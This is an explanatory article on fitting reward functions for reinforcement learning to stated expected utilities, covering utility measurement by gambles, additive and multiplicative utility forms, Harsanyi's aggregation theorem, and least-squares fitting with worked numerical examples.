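# Fitting a learned reward function to expected utilities

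## What it means to fit a reward to expected utilities

A reward function assigns a number to what an artificial agent does. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, trains the agent by trial and error to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. A designer can write the whole function by hand or leave some numbers in it to be set from data. Fitting a reward to expected utilities is a version of the second approach. The designer states how good some outcomes are, and a computer adjusts the unset numbers until the rewards come close to the stated values.

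People fit a reward function because they can judge only a few cases, while training needs a score for every case the agent might meet. *Goal completion*, a blog post on learning rewards from human behaviour, gives an example in which a simulated rocket must dock with a space station. The rocket has 100 possible positions, 100 possible velocities and seven possible accelerations, which makes 70,000 combinations to score, more than anyone would want to judge one at a time. The reward in the post needs only four numbers: a bonus for being docked, a penalty for each turn, a penalty for accelerations that make passengers uncomfortable, and a much larger penalty for accelerations that kill some of them. These four numbers determine all 70,000 scores.

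For a toy rocket, the designer can roughly guess the four numbers. Guessing fails in other tasks. Lambert says in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that learning from human preferences emerged for domains where designing a reward function is hard. He also describes learned reward models as proxy objectives, which supply the training signal in place of what people actually want.

### Outcomes, utilities and expected utilities

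An outcome is a way things can turn out. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is. An act usually has several possible outcomes, and its expected utility is the average of their utilities, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

Here the sum runs over the outcomes o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but having to carry the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 in any weather, while leaving it gives 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes would keep the same order, but taking the umbrella would give 4 and leaving it would give 0.6 ·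 2 + 0.4 · 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Choice under uncertainty therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order, and a reward that ranks every outcome correctly can still give the wrong gamble the higher expected value.

The standard way to measure the size of a gap in utility uses lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Suppose Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1. If the traveller finds a certain trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has utility 3/4.

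John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet a few consistency conditions. Real people may not meet these conditions. Lambert objects that human preferences drift over time and that even the visual display of the options influences them. Fitting takes the stated utilities as given, so a perfect fit will reproduce any inconsistencies in them.

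### Attributes, policies and rewards

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to select actions. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto defines a policy as assigning a probability to each possible action in each state. Training changes the policy, and the reward function determines what counts as an improvement.

An attribute, called a "feature" in much of the literature, is a measured property of the agent's behaviour or its outcome, such as speed or safety. Because an attribute must be measurable, it is often a stand-in for the thing of interest. In the driving task in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026), "minimize time" becomes the trip's duration in seconds, "minimize cost" becomes its price in dollars, and "minimize passenger discomfort" becomes a satisfaction score.

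Write x for the list of attributes x₁, …, x_k and w for an equally long list of weights. The simplest reward is a weighted sum:

r(x; w) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_kx_k

Each weight is the amount that one unit of its attribute adds to the reward. In the rocket example, the weights are proportional to 1, −1, −10 and −1000, so one lethal acceleration lowers the reward as much as a thousand turns of delay.

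*Goal completion* notes that when a reward is a weighted sum of attributes, a policy's expected reward is the same weighted sum of its expected attributes, with later steps discounted if the designer wishes. One can therefore average the attributes over the possible outcomes first and apply the weights once.

A reward of any form that closely matches the utility of every outcome also closely matches expected utilities. If the reward is within 0.1 of the utility for every outcome, then the expected reward of any policy is within 0.1 of its expected utility, because an average of errors cannot be larger than the largest error. But the designer has judged only some outcomes, and the agent may reach others where the error could be larger.

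### The fitting problem

Fitting the reward function means choosing the weights w so that r(xⁱ; w) is close to a target U(xⁱ) across the cases x¹, …, xⁿ. The target is the utility of the case, or its expected utility if the case is a gamble or a policy with uncertain results.

A data set of four agents is enough to show most of the ways a fit can succeed or fail. Each agent scores 0 or 1 on speed and on safety, and a designer has given each agent a target utility.

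| Agent | Speed | Safety | Target utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designer could have reached these targets with the lottery method. The designer would set D, which is neither fast nor safe, at 0 and C, which is both, at 1. B would then get 0.5 if the designer found it exactly as good as an even chance of C or D, and A would get 0.2 if the designer found it exactly as good as a one-in-five chance of C, with D otherwise.

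The table gives no target for an agent that scores 0.5 on both attributes, or for one that is twice as fast as A. A fitted reward scores those agents too, which is both the purpose of fitting it and the main risk. The target for C is also larger than the targets for A and B combined, which makes the example harder to fit with a weighted sum than it looks.

To fit a reward, the designer makes four choices. The first is the source of targets, which might be direct judgements, measured results or comparisons between pairs of cases. The second is the form of the reward, such as the weighted sum above or a neural network. The third is the loss, a number that measures how badly the reward fits the targets or comparisons, for instance the sum of the squared differences between reward and target. The fourth is the procedure used to search for weights that make the loss small.

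Recent work shows that one can change one of these and keep the others. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses two methods to fit a weighted sum to preferences between pairs of imagined courses of behaviour, with the same attributes, data and form of reward in both. One method uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one option to another is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) of the difference in their rewards. The other uses a linear program to look for weights that satisfy the recorded preferences as constraints. Shi and Knox also fit a weighted sum to preferences, but they use each answer to rule out part of the space of possible weights, and they choose the next question to cut the remaining region about in half. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which concerns language models, uses rankings of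 several responses at once and chooses the weights that make the observed rankings most likely.

### The free zero point and unit

In the holiday example, the choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. With 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok's utility would have been 4, still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Each new utility is four times the old one plus one. In general, if U represents someone's preferences, so does a · U + b for any positive a and any b, and replacing U with it changes no choice between acts.

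Temperature is a familiar parallel. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and units, and it makes no sense to say that 20 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as 10. *Terminology suggestion*, a short forum post, proposes saying "degrees utility" as a reminder of this.

The same change turns the four agents' targets of 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 0 into 1.8, 3, 5 and 1, which express exactly the same preferences. This affects how a reward can be compared with a target.

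The difference between a reward and its target expected utility is meaningful only if both are on the same scale. A reward of 3 for agent B matches the target exactly on the new scale but is far off on the old one. The size of the loss also depends on the unit. An error of 0.1 on the old scale is 0.4 on the new one, so a squared loss is sixteen times as large for the same quality of fit. Changing the scale does not change the ratios between gaps. For example, the gap from D to B is half the gap from D to C on both scales. A reward that matches the target on all such ratios matches it on everything that matters for choice.

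The reward function must be able to represent different zero points. Agent D scores 0 on both attributes, so a weighted sum gives it 0 whatever the weights are. This matches the old target of 0 but not the new target of 1. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the sum and fit it along with the weights.

In training, multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy, so Shi and Knox treat only the direction of the weight vector as meaningful, not its length. Adding a constant to the total reward for a whole course of behaviour doesn't change the best policy either. But agents often receive reward step by step, and adding a constant to each step's reward may change it. For example, if a version of the rocket task ended at docking and gave a reward of −1 for every turn before that, adding 2 to each turn's reward would make it +1, and the best policy would be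 never to dock.

Each person's utilities have their own scale. Even if two designers each set their worst case to 0 and their best to 1, the lottery method gives no reason to think that their units are equal. Averaging their targets therefore requires a further assumption about how to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

### Gradients and convex losses

Most searches for good weights use the gradient, which can be illustrated with a single weight. Suppose one agent has a speed of 1 and a target of 3, and the reward is w times speed. The squared loss is then (w − 3)². Plotted against w, the loss forms a valley with its lowest point at w = 3.

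At the starting point, w = 0, the loss is 9 and its slope is −6, so the loss falls as w rises, at a rate of 6 per unit of w. The first step raises w by a tenth of the slope's magnitude, to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the next step raises w to 1.08. The steps get shorter as the slope approaches zero, and w approaches 3.

With many weights, the loss has a slope for each weight, and the gradient is the list of these slopes. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a gradient method repeatedly moves the weights the opposite way. The method uses only the slope at the current weights, which is why it can work with millions of weights. It can also get stuck for the same reason. If the loss has two valleys, one deeper than the other, a gradient method that starts on the shallower valley's side of the ridge will typically settle there, because the local slope gives no information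 about the deeper valley.

A convex loss rules this out. Farina (2024), in *The special case of convex functions*, offers a bowl as the mental picture. The exact definition is that the function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. For any two settings of the weights, v and w, and any t between 0 and 1,

L((1 − t)v + tw) ≤ (1 − t)L(v) + tL(w)

In the example, the loss is 4 at both w = 1 and w = 5. The straight line between those points stays at height 4, while the loss between them dips to 0. When a loss is convex, every local minimum is a global one, so weights that no small change can improve are the best possible. They may still fit poorly, since the lowest possible loss can be well above zero.

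### Two meanings of convexity

"Convex" can describe how the loss varies with the weights for fixed data, or how the reward varies with the attributes for fixed weights. These two uses have little to do with each other. A reward is convex in an attribute if each additional unit of the attribute adds more than the one before, and concave if each adds less. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that another ducat is worth less to someone the richer they are, which makes the utility of money concave. A designer might think the value of safety is concave too.

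Either kind of convexity can occur without the other. The reward w · speed², with w positive, is convex in speed, since going from 1 to 2 adds three times as much as going from 0 to 1. But the speeds in the data are known numbers, so the reward for each case is w times a constant, and the squared loss is convex in w, as before. Replacing speed² with the square root of speed makes the reward concave in speed, but the loss is still convex in w.

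The reward w₁ · w₂ · speed is linear in speed, but its squared loss is not convex in the weights. Suppose the data contain one case, with a speed of 1 and a target of 1. The weights (1, 1) fit it perfectly, and so do (−1, −1), because the two minus signs cancel. The weights (0, 0), halfway between them, give a reward of 0 and a squared loss of 1. A convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Neural reward models multiply weights together across layers in much the same way.

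## When a weighted sum of attributes can match a utility

No weighted sum matches the targets of all four agents. Weights of 0.2 on speed and 0.5 on safety match the targets of agents A and B, but give agent C 0.7 instead of its target of 1.0. Adding a constant does not help, because agent D's target of 0 forces the constant to be 0. The mismatch comes from the designer's preferences, so a better search for weights cannot remove it. Comparing two coin flips is enough to detect the mismatch, and that comparison depends on how the targets are derived from gambles.

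### Measuring a utility with the standard gamble

Decision theorists call the lottery method from the previous section the standard gamble. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which a person is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

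*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains why one may average numbers obtained in this way. For a coin flip between A and B, the key step is to replace A with the equally good gamble that gives a 0.2 chance of C and otherwise D, and B with the equally good gamble that gives a 0.5 chance of C and otherwise D. Only C and D are then possible, and the chance of C is 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.35. So the coin flip has a utility of 0.35, the average of 0.2 and 0.5.

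The method can also assign utilities to outcomes outside the range between the two endpoints. Suppose a fifth agent injures someone, and the designer finds D exactly as good as a gamble with a 99% chance of C and a 1% chance of the fifth agent. The gamble must have utility 0, like D, so the fifth agent has utility −99. If the designer had said 99.9% instead, the fifth agent's utility would have been −999. The measured utility of a very bad outcome therefore depends heavily on judgements about very small chances.

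In experiments, people making such judgements tend to give small probabilities too much weight and medium and large ones too little. Suppose a designer treats a 60% chance as if it were 50%. The designer will then record a utility of 0.6 for an outcome that is really halfway between the worst and the best. If speed alone and safety alone were each worth half as much as both together, the designer's answers would put each at 0.6, and a weighted sum would seem to fail when it should fit.

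In experiments in the 1950s, Coombs and Komorita used the same probability in every question so that the distortion in how people weight probabilities would cancel. It cancels if the weight depends only on the probability. The Allais paradox, a common pattern of choices that breaks the rules of expected utility, suggests that the weight can depend on the outcomes as well. Utilities may also curve differently for gains and losses, so mixing the two in an experiment can make the estimates of both wrong.

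### Additive independence

Attributes are additively independent if a person is indifferent between any two gambles that give each attribute, taken separately, the same chances. Bacchus and Grove (1995), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, use this definition. The chance of high speed may matter and so may the chance of high safety, but it must not matter whether the two tend to come together. The condition holds exactly when the utility is a sum of functions of one attribute each:

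U(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

If the utility has this form, the expected utility is a sum of averages, and each average depends on the chances of one attribute alone. For the converse with two attributes, pick a reference level for each, x₀ and y₀, and compare two coin flips. One is between (x, y) and (x₀, y₀), and the other is between (x, y₀) and (x₀, y). Both give the same chances of x and of y, so a person with additively independent attributes is indifferent between them, and

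U(x, y) + U(x₀, y₀) = U(x, y₀) + U(x₀, y)

With U(x₀, y₀) set to 0, the utility of any pair is the utility of its x part plus the utility of its y part.

The four agents fail this test. A coin flip between C and D gives an even chance of high speed and an even chance of high safety, and so does a coin flip between A and B. But under the designer's targets, the C–D flip is worth 0.5 and the A–B flip is worth 0.35. Changing the zero point and unit would not remove the difference.

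This designer wants speed and safety together. Bacchus and Grove describe a similar preference for health and wealth, where having both has utility 5, health alone 2, wealth alone 1, and neither 0. A gamble that makes all four combinations equally likely has expected utility 2. An even chance of both or neither has expected utility 2.5, although the chances of health and of wealth are the same in both gambles. One attribute can also substitute for another. If either of a vehicle's two brakes can stop it, each brake alone might have utility 0.9 and the pair 1.0, and the owner would rather be sure of one brake than have an even chance of both or neither.

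A designer who compares only sure outcomes may never notice that additive independence fails. Weights of 0.2 and 0.5 rank the four agents correctly, from lowest to highest, as D, A, B and C, but they can misrank gambles. The designer is indifferent between B and a coin flip between C and D, since both are worth 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.5 for B but only 0.35 for the flip, so it ranks B higher.

Additive independence alone doesn't guarantee a weighted sum, because the functions f₁ to f_k may be curved (discussed in a later section). Curvature makes no difference with only two levels of speed and two of safety, since a straight line passes through any two points. Therefore, no sum of one function of speed and one of safety can match all four targets. Such a sum can only approximate them, as the least-squares fit in the next section does.

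### Multiplicative utility

The next simplest form keeps one function per attribute but allows the functions to multiply. It needs a weaker condition, utility independence, which *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* introduced. Safety is utility independent of speed if the designer's preferences between gambles on safety alone are the same at every fixed speed. The designer may still care more about safety in a fast agent than in a slow one, as long as the speed doesn't change which of these gambles the designer prefers.

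The condition fails in some plausible cases. A designer might want a safe agent to be fast and an unsafe one to be slow. The designer's preference about speed would then reverse when safety changed, so speed would not be utility independent of safety.

Suppose that each of two attributes is utility independent of the other. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities of the separate attributes, each running from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and let k₁ and k₂ be their weights. The joint utility then has the form

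U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + K·k₁k₂·u₁u₂

where K is a constant that sets the strength of the interaction. With K = 0 this is a plain sum. Otherwise one can multiply by K, add 1 and factor the result, which gives the form that extends to any number of attributes:

1 + K·U = (1 + K·k₁u₁)(1 + K·k₂u₂) … (1 + K·k_nu_n)

The weights k₁, …, k_n determine K, because U is 1 when every attribute is at its best level, so K must satisfy 1 + K = (1 + K·k₁) … (1 + K·k_n).

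For the four agents, k₁ is A's target of 0.2 and k₂ is B's target of 0.5. They add up to 0.7, so the product term must supply the remaining 0.3 of C's target. Since k₁k₂ = 0.1, K is 3. The condition on K holds as well, because 1 + 3 = 4 and (1 + 0.6)(1 + 1.5) = 1.6 · 2.5 = 4. The fitted utility is

U = 0.2 · speed + 0.5 · safety + 0.3 · speed · safety

and it gives A, B, C and D exactly 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.

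The exact fit is weak evidence for the form because the scale already fixes C at 1 and D at 0, leaving two adjustable weights to match two targets. Testing the form requires an intermediate level. If the designer considers a slow, half-safe agent exactly as good as a coin flip between D and B, utility independence requires a fast, half-safe agent to be exactly as good as a coin flip between A and C, which is worth 0.6. If the designer values that agent at only 0.3, perhaps because partial safety is of little use at high speed, the form is wrong.

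With three or more attributes, the condition is mutual utility independence, which means that every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest. Keeney (1974) showed in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* that checking only as many assumptions as there are attributes is enough, rather than checking every group. Each assumption concerns either trade-offs between two attributes or gambles on one, so a person can judge it directly. Raiffa and Keeney (1975) explain the theory and procedures in their book, *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*.

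The sum of the weights shows how the attributes interact. Keeney (1975) explains in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* that the utility is additive when the weights sum to exactly 1. A sum below 1 makes K positive, so the attributes reinforce each other, as speed and safety do. A sum above 1 puts K between −1 and 0, so the attributes partly substitute for each other. For the two brakes, the weights sum to 1.8 and the product term is −0.8.

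Keeney fitted the two-attribute form to the preferences of a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The attributes were the percentage of requested blood that the hospital lacked and the percentage that went out of date. He checked utility independence with her and obtained a utility that appeared to represent her preferences reasonably well. He also describes a study in which Yntema and Klem measured how twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of aircraft landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They used a more general "multilinear" form, which has a separate constant for each combination of attributes and needed eight constants for three attributes. Each pilot then chose between forty pairs of landings, and Yntema and Klem judged that these choices agreed satisfactorily with the fitted utilities.

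Keeney recommends the additive and multiplicative forms for problems with about four or more attributes, even as approximations when the conditions hold only roughly. A designer who fits a reward can instead add speed times safety as a third attribute with its own free weight, which keeps the reward a weighted sum. The reward can then match any four targets, including those of the designer who wants unsafe agents to be slow. Whether a weighted sum can match a utility therefore depends on the list of attributes as well as on the utility.

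### Sums over small groups of attributes

Adding a product for every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, as ten attributes have 45 pairs and more than a thousand combinations in all. Usually only some attributes interact. Suppose the four agents also differ in price, and the designer's view of price depends on safety but not on speed. The utility might then be a sum of two tables:

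U = f(speed, safety) + g(safety, price)

Coin flips can test this form too. With safety fixed, the designer compares a flip between "fast and cheap" and "slow and expensive" with a flip between "fast and expensive" and "slow and cheap". If the designer is indifferent between such flips for all levels of speed, price and safety, then speed and price are conditionally additively independent given safety, and the two tables suffice.

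Peter Fishburn showed in 1967 that a utility is a sum of functions of chosen groups of attributes, which may overlap, if and only if the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same chances to every combination of attribute values within each group. According to *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014), Bacchus and Grove coined the name "generalised additive independence" and showed that simpler tests on pairs of attribute sets can together establish such a form. They represent the results as a graph with a point for each attribute. A missing line between two points means that the two attributes are additively independent once all the others are fixed, and the remaining lines show the groups in the sum.

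Overlapping groups make the separate tables ambiguous. Adding 1 to every entry of f in which the agent is safe and subtracting 1 from every such entry of g leaves U unchanged. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) describes this as utility flowing between the terms through their shared attribute, and concludes that the values in one table have no meaning on their own. A designer therefore can't fill in f by asking how good "fast and safe" is in isolation. Fishburn's remedy was to use reference levels. For example, f can be the utility of each combination of speed and safety at a fixed price, and g the change in utility when the price moves away from that level at a fixed speed.

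The form determines how many numbers the designer must supply or the computer must fit. The table lists these counts for ten attributes, excluding the two numbers that set the zero point and unit.

| Form of the utility | Two levels per attribute | Five levels per attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 9 | 9 |
| Sum of one free function per attribute | 9 | 39 |
| Multiplicative | 10 | 40 |
| Sum over nine overlapping pairs | 18 | 183 |
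| Multilinear | 1,022 | 1,052 |
| Separate utility for every combination | 1,022 | 9,765,623 |

The multiplicative form has only one more parameter than the sum of free functions, but it uses a single K for every pair, so all the interactions must follow one pattern. It is also harder to fit because, with three or more attributes, its weights multiply one another and the squared loss may not be convex in them. Sums over groups allow different interactions for different pairs, and their loss stays convex because the reward is linear in the table entries. However, the number of entries grows quickly with the size of the largest group.

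### What a weight measures

In Keeney's scaling, an attribute's weight is the utility gained when that attribute goes from its worst level to its best while the others stay at their worst. The weight therefore depends on which levels count as worst and best.

Suppose a passenger would pay a dollar to save two minutes, whatever the length or price of the trip. If the available trips last 20 to 40 minutes and cost $10 to $15, times differ by up to 20 minutes and prices by up to $5, which is worth 10 minutes to the passenger. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 2/3 for time and 1/3 for price. If prices instead run from $10 to $40, the price range is worth 60 minutes, and the weights become 1/4 for time and 3/4 for price. The passenger would still pay a dollar to save two minutes, even though the new weights make time look less important than price.

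The designer makes the reverse, more damaging mistake by keeping the weights of 2/3 and 1/3 after the price range widens. Under the resulting reward, a dollar is worth a third of a minute, a sixfold error. It is therefore risky to ask people how important an attribute is in general. A question about a specific change, such as whether going from 40 minutes to 20 matters more than going from $15 to $10, has a definite answer.

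Units have the same effect in a raw weighted sum. Measuring price in cents divides its weight by 100 and leaves every choice unchanged, so a small weight is no sign that an attribute matters little. When attributes interact, even the zero point affects the weights. Suppose the designer of the four agents records risk, equal to 1 minus safety, in place of safety. The fitted utility becomes

U = 0.5 + 0.5 · speed − 0.5 · risk − 0.3 · speed · risk

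The weight on speed has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, although every agent's utility is unchanged, because the weight now gives the value of speed in a safe agent rather than an unsafe one.

### Weighted sums across people

A reward may have to serve several people whose utilities differ. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for a weighted sum of their utilities in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It has three premises. Each person's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory, and so does the overall ranking. The overall ranking also satisfies a Pareto condition, under which a gamble that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that the overall utility is

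V = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_nU_n + c

with positive weights. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add that for given utility scales the weights are unique if, for each person, there are two gambles between which everyone else is indifferent and that person is not.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the sum with the same kind of coin flips that tested the four agents. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In the first gamble, a coin decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In the second, it decides which of them gets the fruit they like, and the other person gets a coconut. Both gambles give Ann an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so neither has any reason to prefer one gamble. By the Pareto condition, the two gambles are therefore equally good overall. It follows that the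 value of pleasing both is the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone.

The Pareto condition requires the designer to be indifferent between the two coin flips when the attributes are people's utilities, but nothing requires this when they are speed and safety. Anyone who cares about equality has a reason to reject the condition, because the first gamble always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off and the second never does. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes this objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, though she mainly discusses a dispute over what the theorem's utilities measure.

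Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen replied that the theorem yields "only linearity". Standard gambles show how a person ranks risks, and the resulting numbers need not measure how well the person's life goes. Weymark formalized this point in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). Any increasing function of a person's utility ranks gambles in the same order, so it is arbitrary to choose a scale on which the overall value is a straight sum. If well-being were the square root of the gamble-based utility, for instance, Harsanyi's sum would add up the squares of people's well-being, which few utilitarians would accept.

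Greaves answers that words such as "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but their usage did not settle whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. In her view, Harsanyi was therefore free to settle this with gambles, and the dispute is about the meaning of a word. Sen thought that people could judge gaps in well-being by introspection. If he was right, there was already a scale to compare with Harsanyi's, and the objection still applies.

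Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) give a more formal reply in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being, measured without gambles. They assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to gambles while obeying Harsanyi's premises. By his theorem, the extended ranking is a weighted sum of gamble-based utilities. This sum must agree with the ranking by total well-being on sure outcomes. Under some technical conditions, the two can agree everywhere only if each person's gamble-based utility is a linear function of their well-being, so that the two scales differ only in zero point and unit. The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the ranking can be extended to gambles in this way. A utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by the sum of the square roots of gamble-based utilities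 would have to reject that assumption.

The dispute matters less for fitting a reward than it does for ethics. Sen and Weymark accept the theorem itself, so a designer who accepts its premises can use a weighted sum of gamble-based utilities without calling them well-being. Choosing the weights is harder. Greaves concedes that the theorem supports only a weighted sum, and it does not require the weights to be equal on any particular scale.

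Karni and Weymark scale each person's utilities from 0 for that person's worst outcome to 1 for the best. They get equal weights by adding the moral judgement that equal differences on these scales are equally important. They acknowledge that this treats people as having the same capacity for well-being even if they do not. The scale also depends on the options available, as the passenger's weights did. Adding an option twice as far above Ann's worst outcome as her old best was halves her utilities for the old options and her influence on the choice between them.

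## Fitting the weights to utility numbers

No weighted sum matches the targets of all four agents, so the designer has to accept some error and decide where it should fall. Least squares, the usual method, makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Halving the sum leaves the best weights where they are and makes the slopes tidier:

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xⁱ − Uⁱ)²

The sum runs over the cases, w·xⁱ is the weighted sum of the attributes of case i, and Uⁱ is that case's target. For the four agents, with no constant term, the loss is

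L = ½[(w₁ − 0.2)² + (w₂ − 0.5)² + (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²]

Agent D adds nothing, since its reward and its target are both 0 whatever the weights are.

### The best compromise

The slope of the loss for one weight is the sum, over the cases, of each case's error times its value of that attribute. At the minimum every slope is zero. If X is the table of attributes, with one row per case, and U is the list of targets, setting the slopes to zero gives the normal equations:

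XᵀX w = XᵀU

For the four agents, the equations are 2w₁ + w₂ = 1.2 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.5, which give weights of 0.3 for speed and 0.6 for safety. The rewards for A, B and C are then 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. A and B are each 0.1 too high and C is 0.1 too low, so the errors sum to zero over the fast agents (A and C) and over the safe agents (B and C).

Davenport (2021) notes that the normal equations are both necessary and sufficient for a minimum of the least-squares loss. The second derivatives of the loss make up the matrix XᵀX, and the curvature of the loss along any direction v in weight space is Σ (v·xⁱ)². This sum of squares is never negative, so the loss is convex in the weights, and a point with zero slopes must be a minimum rather than a peak or a saddle point. The targets do not appear in XᵀX, so the loss is convex even if they are mistaken or inconsistent.

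The minimum is unique if the curvature is positive in every direction, which means that any change to the weights changes at least one reward in the data. This requires at least as many cases as weights, and no attribute can be a weighted sum of the others throughout the data. *Inference for Projection Parameters in Linear Regression* (2023) states the equivalent condition for a whole population of cases, which is that the matrix in the normal equations has an inverse.

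Leaving out the constant is safe here only because D's target is 0. With a constant, the best weights are 0.35 and 0.65, the constant is −0.075, and the reward misses every agent's target by 0.075. If the designer had used the other scale from the first section, with targets of 1.8, 3, 5 and 1, the weights without a constant would be about 1.87 and 3.07. Speed would then count for 61% as much as safety instead of 50%, so an arbitrary choice of zero point would have changed the trade-off between them. With a constant, the ratio of the weights is the same on both scales.

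### Gradient descent and its speed

With two weights, one can solve the normal equations by hand. Gradient descent reaches the same answer by repeated small corrections. With a step size of 0.5, each update subtracts half the gradient, and the weights move from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.75), (0.225, 0.45) and (0.375, 0.6375). Their distance to the best weights halves with each update, from 0.67 to 0.34, 0.17 and 0.08.

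The rate of convergence depends on the curvature of the loss, which is given by the eigenvalues of XᵀX. Here XᵀX has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the curvature is 3 in the direction where both weights rise together and 1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. *Why Momentum Really Works*, an illustrated article on optimisation, shows that the errors in such directions shrink independently. With step size α, each update multiplies the error in a direction with eigenvalue λ by 1 − αλ. A step size of 0.5 gives factors of −0.5 and 0.5, so both errors halve at every step. The sum of the weights overshoots its best value each time, while their difference approaches its best value from one side.

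The errors shrink only if αλ is between 0 and 2 for every eigenvalue λ. The largest eigenvalue is 3, so the step size must be below 2/3. With a step size of 0.7, the error in the sum of the weights would grow by 10% at each update, and the weights would swing more and more widely around the minimum even though the loss is convex. Convergence is fastest when the step size is 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest eigenvalues, which is 0.5 here. Even then, the speed depends on the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which is 3 here. When the condition number is in the thousands, gradient descent can take thousands of updates.

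### Which cases are common

The weights 0.3 and 0.6 are a compromise between three agents that count equally. If C is counted ten times, perhaps because the designer collected ten agents like it, the best weights are about 0.343 and 0.643. The error on C falls to 0.014, while the errors on A and B rise to 0.143. If a weighted sum could match every target, repeating C would not change the best weights.

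*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) works out the consequences for regression in general. When the true relation is not a weighted sum, the best weights depend on how the cases are distributed as well as on the relation itself. They therefore vary from one random sample to another even if every target is exact. A designer who scored only A and C would get an exact fit with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, while one who scored only B and C would get an exact fit with 0.5 and 0.5. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a model's form as wrong if its best parameters depend on how the cases are distributed.

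A designer can use that definition as a test by refitting the reward to a different mix of cases and checking whether the weights move by more than chance would explain. The designer can estimate the chance variation by resampling, which means drawing cases at random from the data, with repeats allowed, refitting the weights to each draw and looking at their spread. Textbook error margins can be misleading because they assume that the reward function has the right form. Buja and colleagues compared resampled and textbook margins in a regression on homelessness in 505 districts of Los Angeles. The resampled margin was 1.8 times the textbook one for the share of industrial buildings and 0.6 times the textbook one for median income.

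If the reward function has the wrong form, any mix of cases will favor some kinds of cases over others. The fit will be closest where the data are densest, so it makes sense to collect more cases of the kind the trained agent is likely to meet, as far as anyone can predict them.

### Noisy targets

Expected utilities are often estimated from a few trials. Suppose each run of agent B ends in a success worth 1 or a failure worth 0, with equal chances. Its expected utility is 0.5, but the average of four runs has a standard deviation of 0.25. If three of the four runs succeed, the target becomes 0.75 and the best weights move from (0.3, 0.6) to about (0.217, 0.767). The weight on safety rises by two thirds of the error in B's target, and the weight on speed falls by one third of it, although B does not have the speed attribute.

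Such errors average out over many cases, provided they raise the targets as much as they lower them overall. Buja and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, fitting to noisy values gives the same weights as fitting to their averages, even if the reward function's form is wrong. *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (2026) adds that the fitted weights can be biased in a finite sample, although they converge on the best ones. The designer therefore doesn't need a good estimate of each expected utility. One run from each of a thousand varied agents can work as well as a hundred runs from each of ten, and often better.

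Fitting to every run separately gives the same weights as fitting to each agent's average and counting the agent once per run. This is desirable if a weighted sum is the right form, because an average over more runs is more precise. If it is the wrong form, the extra runs also pull the fit towards the agents that happened to get them, as the ten copies of C did.

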